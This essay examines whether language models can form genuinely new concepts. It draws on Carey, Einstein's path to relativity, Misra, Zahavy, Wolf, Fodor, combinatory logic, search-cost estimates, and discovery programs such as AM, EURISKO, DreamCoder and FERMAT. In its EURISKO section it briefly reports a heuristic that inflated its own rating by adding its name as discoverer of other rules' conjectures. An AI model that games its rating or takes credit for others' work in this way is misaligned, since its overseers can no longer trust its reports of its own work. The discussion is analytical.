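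The model is also compatible with recombination. The replacement axiom, that the Sun is at the centre, contains no concept that earlier astronomers lacked, and Aristarchus had proposed it some 1,800 years before Copernicus. A change can therefore transform a conceptual space in Boden's sense and still be a new arrangement of old concepts. Schapiro and colleagues are optimistic about AI, and sketch a system that would build such a network from a field's literature, collect its open problems and have a language model propose changes.

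### Carey on placeholders

Carey's best-known example, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), is how children learn to count. At about two, many children can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. If someone asks them for two toys, they hand over a handful. They learn what "one" means first, then "two" some months later, and then "three". Usually between three and a half and four, they seem to understand the whole system all at once and can count out six toys as readily as three.

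Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The number words begin as placeholders, so all the child knows about "six" is that it comes after "five" and before "seven". Children can also keep track of collections of up to three or four objects. Eventually they notice that going one word further along the list matches adding one object to a collection, and they extend this pattern to the rest of the list. Carey argues that children could not have assembled "exactly six" from what they had before, because infants can represent exact numbers only up to three or four, and larger numbers only roughly.

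Scientists use placeholders too. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever parents pass on that determines a trait, and deliberately left open what genes were made of. Biologists knew genes by their relations to traits and to one another for decades before they learned that genes are made of DNA.

Carey's critics doubt that bootstrapping produces anything so new. In 2006 Lance Rips and colleagues pointed out that a child's early experience fits other patterns equally well, such as a list of numbers that starts again after ten. They concluded that a child who picks the right pattern must already have some idea of how numbers continue. This is close to Jerry Fodor's older argument that nobody can learn a concept they could not already express.

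The first stage of bootstrapping should suit a language model well, because the model learns words from their relations to other words. Misra described an early example in an interview on The a16z Show, *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026). In 2020 he invented a small formal language for searching a database of cricket statistics. He wrote about 1,500 English questions with their translations into this language, and for each new question he gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the few most similar pairs. GPT-3 had not been trained on the language, but it translated the new questions. Where he could see the model's probabilities, the probabilities of the new language's symbols rose with each example.

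GPT-3 did not need a new concept for this, because the symbols stood for things that cricket followers already understood. The second stage, filling in the placeholder, is harder to do from text alone. A child learns what "six" means by handling objects, and a biologist learns what a "gene" is by experiment. A language-model agent can do something similar in mathematics by trying out a definition on examples. Carey's account is therefore a much weaker objection to models that can test their own definitions than to models that only read.

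### Einstein's route to relativity

Before Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it by comparing the speed of light in two directions, and found no difference. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the difference. Einstein assumed instead that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. Djajadikerta writes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known data about equally well.

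They even shared an equation for time. Suppose that one observer gives an event the position x and the time t. A second observer, moving past at speed v, gives it the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²).

Suppose the first observer sees two flashes of light at the same time, t = 0. One is at x = 0 and the other is 300,000 kilometres away, the distance light travels in a second. For a second observer moving towards the distant flash at 60% of the speed of light, the near flash still happens at t′ = 0, but the distant one happens at t′ = −0.6 ÷ 0.8 = −0.75, three quarters of a second earlier.

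Lorentz regarded t′ as an aid to calculation and thought true time was the same for everyone. Einstein took t′ to be time in the ordinary sense, so the two observers disagree about what is simultaneous and neither is wrong. Other parts of physics then had to change. Momentum, for example, changed from mass times velocity, mv, to mv ÷ √(1 − v²/c²), which is 25% larger at 60% of the speed of light.

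Almost all the ingredients of special relativity existed before Einstein's theory, which is consistent with the recombination view. Galileo had used a principle of relativity for ordinary motion, James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism contained a fixed speed of light, and Hendrik Lorentz had the transformation formula. Henri Poincaré had described how to synchronise clocks with light signals. Einstein later said that reading David Hume and Ernst Mach had helped him question absolute time. But Einstein also dropped absolute time and the ether, which fits the recombination view less well because discarding ideas is not obviously a way of joining, transferring or blending them.

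Einstein worked on general relativity, his theory of gravity, from 1907 to 1915. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) traces the stages of that work. It began with the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, a body has one mass that resists acceleration, mᵢ, and another that gravity acts on, m_g, so that mᵢa = m_g g. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion, which makes a equal to g for every body, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why the masses are equal.

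In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed room that is accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, which physicists call the equivalence principle. This principle also led to new predictions, including that gravity should bend light, because a beam of light crossing the accelerating room would appear to curve towards the floor.

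Here too Einstein connected two familiar situations, much as Koestler described. The next stage was an even clearer case of recombination. In 1912 Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help, and they took over Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. By 1913 they had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly thought that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein spent two years on a worse version before he returned to the earlier approach. In November 1915 he arrived at

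Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ,

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it.

Combining the same concepts, field theory and special relativity, could also produce an incorrect theory of gravity. Gunnar Nordström did this in 1912 and 1913. His theory was consistent, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and did not predict that gravity bends light.

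In both special and general relativity, Einstein took something that physicists treated as a convenience or a coincidence, made it a basic fact about the world, and gave up whatever conflicted with it. This is the best evidence in the history of relativity for the view that breakthroughs need more than recombination. But a program can also list a theory's assumptions and drop them one at a time. Most of the resulting theories would be worthless, and Einstein's achievement was to choose the right assumptions to drop.

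### Misra's learned map

Misra (2025) claims in *Language models* that a language model trained on pre-1915 physics would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power. In Misra's view, the model could refine Newton's theory and connect known results, but it could not reject absolute time, because that requires a new conceptual structure.

His argument begins with a mathematical result about training. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, consider a model that learns to predict answers y to questions x after seeing some examples c. A hidden rule θ, which varies from task to task, determines the answers. If training minimises cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, then the best possible predictor is

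q(y | x, c) = Σ p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | c),

where the sum runs over all the possible rules. The ideal model thus considers what each rule would predict and weights it by how probable the examples make that rule. Statisticians call this Bayesian prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether real networks come close to this ideal. In one task, a hidden rule paired each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs. Once the network has seen five pairs, 15 outputs remain, so the right prediction gives each a probability of 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules and the network trained on only 100,000 of them, so it could not have memorised the answers. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matched the correct uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports similar internal patterns in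 larger models. But nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for ordinary language, so those models can't be tested as exactly.

The last step concerns what Misra calls a manifold, roughly a map of what people have written about the world. In the interview, he agreed with his interviewer, Martin Casado, that a model learns this map from text and can move around it but cannot draw a new one. Bayes' rule gives one way to make this precise. Suppose a model gives theory A a probability of 0.9, theory B 0.1, and the true theory C zero. If new evidence is a thousand times likelier under B than under A, the probability of B rises to 0.99. The probability of C stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

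Misra (2026), in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, also contrasts two ways of measuring complexity, by how random the data look and by the length of the shortest program that produces them. The digits of π look random, so someone who studies only the digits cannot predict the next one, but a very short program can produce all of them using the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). Misra argues that deep learning captures the statistics of outputs but misses the program that generates them, and that Einstein found the program.

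Some experiments support him. Djajadikerta describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately but relied on a patchwork of regularities and formed no representation of gravity. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes tests in which predictive systems recovered how the simplest examples worked, but did so less and less as the examples became more complex.

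But the conclusion does not follow from the mathematics. The theorem describes the best predictor for a given set of possible rules, but it does not limit what that set contains. If the set contained every theory a computer program could express, it would contain relativity, and Bayesian updating could find it. The experiments do not settle this either, because Agarwal and colleagues chose the possible rules themselves. They also state that they tested only the tracking and elimination of hypotheses, which is narrower than choosing between models in general.

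A language model gives some probability to every string of text, so with unlimited computing power it would eventually write out Einstein's postulates. It would also write a vast amount of nonsense, and would have to recognise that the postulates were worth keeping. Misra's claim is more plausible if it is about whether a model can recognise this. Casado suggested in the interview that when nearly all the training text supports one view, a model will always repeat that view, and Misra added that it will treat the contrary evidence as an anomaly. But this is only a tendency, and physicists before Einstein had it too.

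Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that models extrapolate from what they learned in training, guided by the prompt. They reject both the idea that models merely repeat text and the idea that they have developed advanced reasoning.

It is hard to say what would prove Misra wrong. In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how a language model had helped him with a problem about paths that visit every point of a network once. The model found solutions for one case after another, and Knuth wrote the general proof. Misra saw this as confirmation that the model had found connections on the existing map, while Knuth had supplied the new one. But if every success by a model shows that the answer was already on the map, no success can count against Misra's argument. The claim that every idea is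 a combination has the same weakness. Testing the argument requires a way to tell beforehand which concepts are on the map, and one approach is to train models only on old texts.

Djajadikerta gives an example that seems to offer such a test. In the nineteenth century, William Farr recorded cholera deaths in London and found more at low elevations, which he attributed to bad air. Djajadikerta thinks an AI system trained on these records could have predicted outbreaks but could not have arrived at a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded one as a variable. That is true of the organism, but John Snow linked cholera to water without identifying it. In the 1850s he took death records from Farr's office, found out which company supplied water to each house, and showed that customers of one company died far more often. This required collecting a new variable, which an agent could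 also do if it can ask for new data, but a model confined to the original table could not.

### The leap to a new hypothesis

Zahavy's argument uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. In deduction, we apply a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white and these beans are from the bag, then these beans are white. In induction, we infer the rule from cases. If the beans we take from the bag are white, we infer that all the beans in it are white. In abduction, we guess an explanation. If we find white beans on a table and know that a bag contains only white beans, we guess that the beans came from the bag. Peirce believed that only abduction introduces new ideas. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best of several given explanations from generating one.

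Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abduction that produced general relativity. He accepts that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might even have avoided Einstein's 1913 mistake. He also accepts that it could detect a contradiction between two parts of physics. But he thinks it could not come up with the equivalence principle.

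His first reason is that Einstein had almost no failed predictions to learn from. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to rebuild physics, and would probably have added Vulcan. His second reason is that Einstein reached the principle by imagining what a falling person feels. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports Zahavy's view that models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a disease, but not the "manipulative" kind, in which a thinker acts on an imagined situation and finds a cause that nobody has yet described.

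Unlike Zahavy, Misra thinks there were many clues that Newton's theory was incomplete. He thinks a model would have identified them but could not have unified them. Some of his clues, such as black holes, came out of Einstein's theory and so could not have led to it. Michelson and Morley's result was a real anomaly, but it bears on special relativity. Zahavy's account of general relativity is more accurate.

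Even so, Einstein had a reason to look for a new theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Physicists could see this conflict without any new measurement. Zahavy accepts that a model could find contradictions of this kind, so it would have had a problem to work on even without failed predictions.

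The role of bodily experience is also uncertain. People had always experienced falling, but nobody before Einstein had thought of the equivalence principle. He combined that experience with a trained physicist's knowledge that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Berzanskis, in *Was Einstein Just Autocomplete?*, argues that Einstein's thought experiments took place inside language because he was manipulating representations, not apparatus. Einstein, however, said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Still, anyone can follow the thought experiment of the accelerating room from a written description, so a thinker without a body could at least check the argument once someone had proposed it.

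Zahavy's remedy is to connect models to simulated worlds where they can act and see the results, though he limits this proposal to the physical sciences. He has since said that he does not think language models are incapable of discovery, and that simply scaling up current systems might lead to new theories in physics.

Tests of abduction have found weaknesses in today's models, but none shows that abduction is impossible for them. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, 2026) brings together many such tests. Models rarely revised their first hypothesis when evidence arrived gradually and they could not ask for more. That is a serious handicap for making a breakthrough like general relativity, for which Einstein had to abandon his 1913 equations after two years' work. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models is still at an early stage and that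 researchers have no widely accepted way to measure it.

Duede and Friedman would object to the whole approach, because they do not think a discoverer needs any particular mental ability. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed a faint, regular signal in data from a radio telescope. She could not explain it, but she is rightly known as the discoverer of pulsars. The example supports their view of how objects are discovered, but a conceptual breakthrough requires more, because someone still had to work out what kind of star could produce the signal.

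### Wolf on good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, attributes the problem to what developers train models to do. *The Einstein AI model* is his response to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discovery into five to ten years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers". He had been an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but was shocked to discover that he was a mediocre researcher. He attributed this to his difficulty questioning what he had learned. In his view, Copernicus and Einstein asked whether everyone might be wrong, which set them apart from even the best students.

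Wolf argues that language models are like good students. Developers train them on what people already believe and test them on hard questions with known answers, so the models fill in gaps between things people know. He considers even AlphaGo's move 37 only an excellent answer to a question set by the rules of Go. In his view, the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent a game as good as Go. An essay published by O'Reilly links this argument to Kuhn, claiming that models can already do something close to normal science but that new paradigms come from people who break with it. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Wolf repeated that the harder part of science is asking original questions.

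Two of Wolf's examples fit the recombination view better than his own. One is CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier developed into a gene-editing tool from a known mechanism that bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. The other is his suggestion that a true breakthrough in mathematics might connect two unrelated fields. Wolf also wrote in 2025 that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. This is out of date, because they have since settled major open problems in mathematics. However, he expected elegant proofs from them soon and said that these would not count as paradigm shifts.

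The training data is also less uniform than Wolf suggests. If a model were trained on everything in print by 1905, its data would include Mach's attack on absolute space and time as well as the textbooks that took them for granted. Identifying which accepted beliefs are worth questioning is much harder than writing "what if everyone is wrong about this?", which any model can do on request.

Training by trial and reward goes beyond imitation, so it addresses part of Wolf's complaint. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing millions of games against itself and favoring the moves that led to wins. Within a day it played better than any human, often with moves that went against the usual advice. Developers use a similar method when they train language models on problems with checkable answers.

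This works when someone can specify what counts as winning. Djajadikerta points out that nobody knows how to write such a rule for scientific theories. Simplicity is one candidate, but J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it was simple but wrong. Agreement with experiment is another, but in 1905 it would have scored Lorentz's and Einstein's theories about equally. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory largely because of what they could do with it in the following years.

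## How far combining known concepts can reach, and what it costs

A language model might fail to reach a new concept by combining the ones it has, either because no combination amounts to the new concept or because the right combination exists but takes too long to find and recognise. More computing power would help only in the second case, where better search methods might help much more.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

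The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for a limit of the first kind in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Suppose an experimenter shows people some cards and calls a few of them "blicks". The people guess a rule, check it against more cards, and eventually work out that a blick is a red square. But to test that rule, they must already be able to think of red squares. Fodor concluded that they had learned what a word means, using a concept they already had. If all learning consists of guessing and testing, it can never widen the range of thoughts a learner can express.

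In 1975 Fodor still accepted that people could learn concepts with obvious parts, such as "red square", by combining the parts. He thought that most everyday concepts, such as "giraffe", had no parts, so people must be born with them. By 2008 he had decided that people could not learn even the composite ones. Few philosophers accept this, but those who reject it disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Carey (2014) replied that bootstrapping creates new primitive concepts and so increases what a learner can express.

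*Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) traces Fodor's mistake to his assumption that anyone who does something was able to do it. A beginner at darts may hit the bullseye once by luck without being able to hit it. Similarly, a learner that generates hypotheses partly at random may come up with one it could not have produced on purpose. If the hypothesis passes the learner's tests, the learner keeps it and can use it from then on. A language model also produces text partly at random, since software usually draws each next piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns.

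Even if Fodor was right, his argument would count against people as much as against language models.

### A few primitives can express any program

Computer science provides another reply, which accepts that learners only combine what they have. A very small set of primitives is enough to express every possible program. One such set has just two operations, which logicians call K and S. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs and applies them to one another in this pattern:

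K x y = x

S x y z = (x z)(y z)

The combination S K K does something neither operation does alone. Given any input z, it becomes (K z)(K z), which K turns into z, so it returns its input unchanged. Longer combinations can add numbers, sort lists or play chess. Any concept that a program could apply is some combination of S and K, so a limit of "only recombining" these two operations would rule out very little for a model.

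Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, used this idea to model how children learn to count. Their program starts with simple operations on small sets and the list of counting words, and it can write definitions that refer to themselves. It searches for definitions that fit examples of how people use number words, favoring short ones. The definition it needs is roughly "if a set has one member, say 'one'; otherwise take a member away, count the rest, and say the next word on the list." For a set of three, the program takes away two members, says "one" for what is left, and moves two words along the list to "three". The same rule works for six or sixty, although none of its parts is a concept of six.

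Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) acknowledge in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* that people who build such models typically assume the primitives in advance. A critic can therefore object that the modellers supplied exactly the parts the answer required. This objection matters for a theory of children's minds, but it matters less for language models because they can write programs in ordinary programming languages, any of which can express whatever S and K can.

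Two kinds of concept need more than combinations of S and K. One kind includes "a program that eventually stops". People can define this concept in one sentence, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it applies, and people cannot always tell either. The other kind is concepts about the physical world. A program can express the pattern in which traits pass from parents to offspring, but someone has to compare the pattern with real peas or flies to find out that genes follow it. The argument from S and K therefore works best in mathematics, and in other sciences it covers only the form of a theory.

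### What the search costs

Being able to express a concept is very different from finding it. Suppose a field has 100 primitives and the concept it needs is an expression of eight primitives, with repeats allowed. There are 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ such expressions. A computer that tried a million per second would need about 317 years to try them all.

Suppose four of the eight parts form a useful piece that someone has already named. The target then has five parts, the name and the four remaining primitives. With 101 options for each part, there are 101⁵, or about 10¹⁰, candidates. That is nearly a million times fewer than before, and the same computer would finish in three hours. Trying every four-part piece takes 100⁴ = 10⁸ attempts, or less than two minutes.

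The difficulty is recognizing that this piece deserves a name before knowing the target. A searcher could name many pieces, hoping to include the useful one, but each extra name adds to the choices at every later step.

| Four-part pieces with a name | Things to choose from | Candidates for the target | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10¹⁶ | 317 years |
| 1 | 101 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3 hours |
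| 50 | 150 | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 51 years |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 million years |

Naming more than about 1,500 pieces makes the search slower than naming none. The searcher therefore has to narrow the 10⁸ pieces to about one in 70,000 while keeping the useful one. Nearly all the difficulty in this example is in judging pieces, since generating them is trivial.

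A language model tries some combinations more often than others, which can greatly reduce the number it has to try. If the right part were always among the model's five most likely choices, an eight-part target would have only 5⁸, or about 390,000, candidates. If one of the eight parts could be any of the 100 options, there would be at most 8 × 100 × 5⁷, or about 62 million, which would still take only a minute to try. With four such parts, the number rises to about 4 × 10¹², which would take seven weeks. This is one way a model could be excellent at combinations with one surprising element but poor at concepts that depart from its training data in several places at once.

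These figures also assume that checking a candidate takes a millionth of a second, but checking a theory of gravity can take years. *Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022) describes how people save time partly by testing ideas in imagination. When people reason about how far they can tip a glass before the water spills, they usually get it wrong, but people who imagine tipping it get it right. A language-model agent can test ideas by running a simulation, provided that someone already knows the rules of the situation well enough to simulate it.

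### Programs that build a library

In library learning, a program learns for itself which pieces of code to name and reuse. A well-known example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020. DreamCoder starts with some primitives and a set of tasks, such as sorting a list. It searches for short programs that solve some of the tasks. It then rewrites the solutions to bring out the pieces they share, and adds a piece to its library if that shortens the library and solutions combined. It also trains a neural network to guess which parts of the library a new task will need. With the larger library and better guesses, it retries the tasks it could not solve before.

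The rule about length is a simple test of whether an intermediate concept is worth having. Suppose a four-part piece occurs in five solutions. Written out each time, it takes 20 parts. With a name, it takes four parts for the definition and one for each use, nine in all, so DreamCoder would keep it. A piece that occurs in only one solution takes four parts without a name and five with one, so DreamCoder would not keep it. This automates, on a small scale, the idea that people recognise a good concept by how often they reuse it.

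The test depends on having easier problems whose solutions share the concept. A program that had solved problems about debts, temperatures and heights above sea level could find that each solution stores an amount and a direction, which is close to the concept of a negative number. If the first problem to require a concept is also the hardest in the field, there are no earlier solutions to compress. DreamCoder's designers also choose the tasks, so they partly influence which concepts will look useful.

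### AM's rediscovery of arithmetic

Programs began inventing mathematical definitions long before language models existed. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM for his 1976 thesis. According to his *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979), it started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and similar structures, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to generalise any concept that turned out to have very few examples. The heuristics proposed tasks and attached reasons to them, and AM always worked on the task with the best reasons.

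Each concept had a definition, a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for "set of sets" checked that a thing and each of its members were sets. AM made new concepts by altering and joining these programs. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout that test, for example, would give a test for lists of lists.

AM arrived at the concept of number by testing random pairs of sets for equality. Hardly any were equal, so it loosened the definition of equality, and one of the results was "has the same size as". It then looked for a standard form for structures of the same size and selected collections of identical marks, which served as the counting numbers. Joining two such collections gave addition, and AM found multiplication in four different ways. Reversing multiplication gave divisors, and AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. It found that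 numbers with exactly three divisors, such as 49, were all perfect squares whose square roots had exactly two. The user renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes". AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

In a typical run, which took about an hour of computing, AM added about 185 concepts, according to the *Results* (1976) chapter of Lenat's thesis. Lenat estimated that 25 were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. He also tested how much AM's method of choosing tasks contributed. When AM chose at random among its 20 best tasks, major discoveries took about three times as long. When it chose at random among all the tasks ever proposed, it was at least a hundred times slower. The heuristics were still proposing the same kinds of task, so the slowdown came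 mostly from choosing badly among them.

AM had more help than Lenat's later summary suggests. In 1979 he wrote that AM had acted alone while a user watched and renamed some concepts. The log in the thesis shows that the user also gave AM faster methods for finding square roots, factors and divisors. The renaming may have mattered too, since a person recognised the numbers with two divisors as something mathematicians already cared about.

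In the same log, AM failed to find negative numbers, though it could have expressed them. It defined subtraction as removing marks from a collection, so two minus three came out as zero because no marks were left to remove. AM used this result to define "less than or equal to". It had lists, addition and equality, which are nearly enough to define negative numbers as pairs, but none of its heuristics used the zero as evidence that its number system was incomplete. AM also identified the numbers with no whole square root, but according to Lenat it never came close to fractions, let alone irrational numbers.

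### Why AM ran dry

Lenat's first explanation was that AM could invent concepts but not heuristics. As its concepts moved further from sets, its original rules of thumb became less useful, and it couldn't develop new ones for number theory. He therefore started a successor, EURISKO, which treated heuristics as concepts and could alter them in the same way.

This went badly for years, and the failure led Lenat to a second explanation. In *EURISKO* (1983), he wrote that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, not mathematical concepts. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a small change to a short program often produced another useful mathematical concept. He thought this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same changes mostly produced rubbish. Heuristics written in Lisp were already long,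 sometimes more than a page, so altering them hardly ever worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that the choice of representation is crucial to forming theories, and asked where the meaning of a machine's concepts resides.

The second explanation fits the calculation of how much search is needed. AM's primitives happened to allow short definitions for elementary arithmetic, but everything beyond it needed long ones. As one remedy, Lenat proposed new primitives that would make the definitions short again, which is what a library provides. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, similarly argued that discovery stops when a program cannot build further concepts from its new ones. But the explanation is uncertain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who called AM a success in its behaviour but a failure in its method, pointed out in an early online discussion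 that nobody had done follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and failed.

Lenat applied the remedy to EURISKO by hand. He split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. As a result, alterations began to produce useful heuristics again. The program also learned to define new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

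EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game about fleets of spaceships, whose rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Most players entered about 20 large ships. EURISKO simulated battles for 1,300 hours and arrived at 96 small, slow, heavily armoured ones, which won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so of running time and removed heuristics he thought were bad. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. He described the discoveries as loopholes in the rules, with little application to real ships.

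EURISKO's results in mathematics were weaker. In 500 hours it considered about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, but it developed no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Its ratings could also go wrong in a way familiar from more recent AI systems. One heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat could not see why. The heuristic had been adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture.

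Lenat thought automated discovery required an easy way to run experiments, but that a simulator would limit what a program could discover. A program that learned from a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. The same limit applies to Zahavy's suggestion that language models should learn from simulated worlds, unless the simulation includes facts that its builders' theories don't explain.

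### Teaching a program what is interesting

Researchers can now use language models to supply the missing judgement. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops mathematics much as AM did. It has nine fixed rules for making definitions. One turns "x times z equals y" into "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means x divides y. Other rules form conjectures, and a separate program tries to prove or refute them.

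In FERMAT, a language model writes short programs that score how interesting each concept is, and FERMAT uses the scores to choose which concepts to develop next. The language model does not write the definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran each scoring program for a minute at a time and counted how many items it led to from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems based on a number theory textbook. The language model then wrote new programs based on the best ones. In a method called EvoAbstract, it also saved useful pieces of those programs in a library.

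With basic arithmetic as the starting point, random choices found 4.4 of the 180 items on average, and the best measure from an earlier hand-built system found 8.6. Scoring programs that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt averaged 6.5. Repeated revision by a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, raised the average to 22.4 without a library and 24.0 with one, a small difference given how widely the results with the library varied over only four runs. When FERMAT started from only zero, the successor function and equality, the library helped early on but finished slightly lower, at 9.6 items compared with 10.2 without it. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to "lock-in", in which the model keeps reusing pieces from its library and stops trying anything different.

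FERMAT found addition, multiplication, divisibility and prime numbers. But by the time it reached prime numbers, it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could rarely do anything useful with them. The lower rows of the table show the same problem, with so many named pieces that the good ones are hard to find. The scoring also rewarded only concepts from the textbook, so a measure that favoured an excellent unknown concept would have received no credit for it. The language models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and a stronger model might write better measures or propose good definitions directly.

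A different approach is to learn from mathematicians' own choices. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean whose contributors list the main results of each file. Gangloff fitted a simple statistical model to features such as the length of a theorem's statement and the number of steps its proof builds on. The statistical model ranked a main result above another theorem from the same subfield in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that saw only the statements scored 76%, and combining the two models gave 81%. When the language model could also see the proofs, it did about as well as the statistical model.

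Adding information about how often later theorems used a result did not improve these predictions. That is encouraging, because a searcher has to judge a piece before anyone has used it. But it may be because mathematicians' choices have little to do with later use, which on its own picked out the main result in only 58% of pairs. A program that learned mathematicians' taste might therefore still name the wrong pieces, since a dull lemma that shortens hundreds of proofs may save more searching than a famous theorem that nobody needs again.

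Accuracy of 78% is also much too low for a search like the one in the table. If the judge compared a useful piece with each of 10⁸ others and picked the useful one 78% of the time, about 22 million would still rank above it. The real number would probably be much smaller, because most random pieces would be easier to reject than the theorems in Mathlib, which people had already thought worth including. But naming the top-ranked pieces would save time only if that number were below about 1,500. Gangloff's results are also about theorems, and a definition has no proof whose length or depth a program could measure.

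## Whether models are limited to concepts that can be put into words

Lenat's program AM could work on a new concept only after writing a definition of it in code. Some critics think language models are similarly limited to what existing words can express. In *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, Landymore reports on an essay in The Verge by one such critic, Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance. Riley accepts that an AI system might remix human knowledge in interesting ways, but thinks it will be "forever trapped in the vocabulary" of its training data.

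This objection combines three claims. The first is that a model trained on text can hold only concepts found in the text. The second is that it can reason only with what it can write. The third is that an agent can keep or share a new concept only by writing it down. Only the third is close to true of today's systems.

### Concepts without a name and concepts without a description

A language model can express a concept that has no name by describing it or making up a word. Before the word "doomscrolling" existed, for example, people could still describe someone who keeps reading bad news on a phone long after meaning to stop. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of language models on recent Korean words, found that a model given the materials for a new word combined them much as people do, although its words differed in length and in the order of the parts.

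Concepts that no description can convey are a harder case. Many people can recognise a friend's walk from a distance, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. The stranger might still learn to recognise the walk from a few videos. Some concepts that are hard to describe can therefore be taught by example, which matters for machines as well.

### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

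The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know many things they cannot tell. One of the examples that Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives is riding a bicycle. Physicists can describe part of what a cyclist does. At speed v and leaning at an angle θ, the cyclist has to follow a curve of radius

r = v² ÷ (g × tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14.5 metres. A beginner who memorises this formula will still fall off, and most good cyclists have never heard of it.

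Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to a whole while relying on parts they do not attend to. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball will miss the stroke. People recognise faces in the same way. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was never more than one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only in a film that showed him walking.

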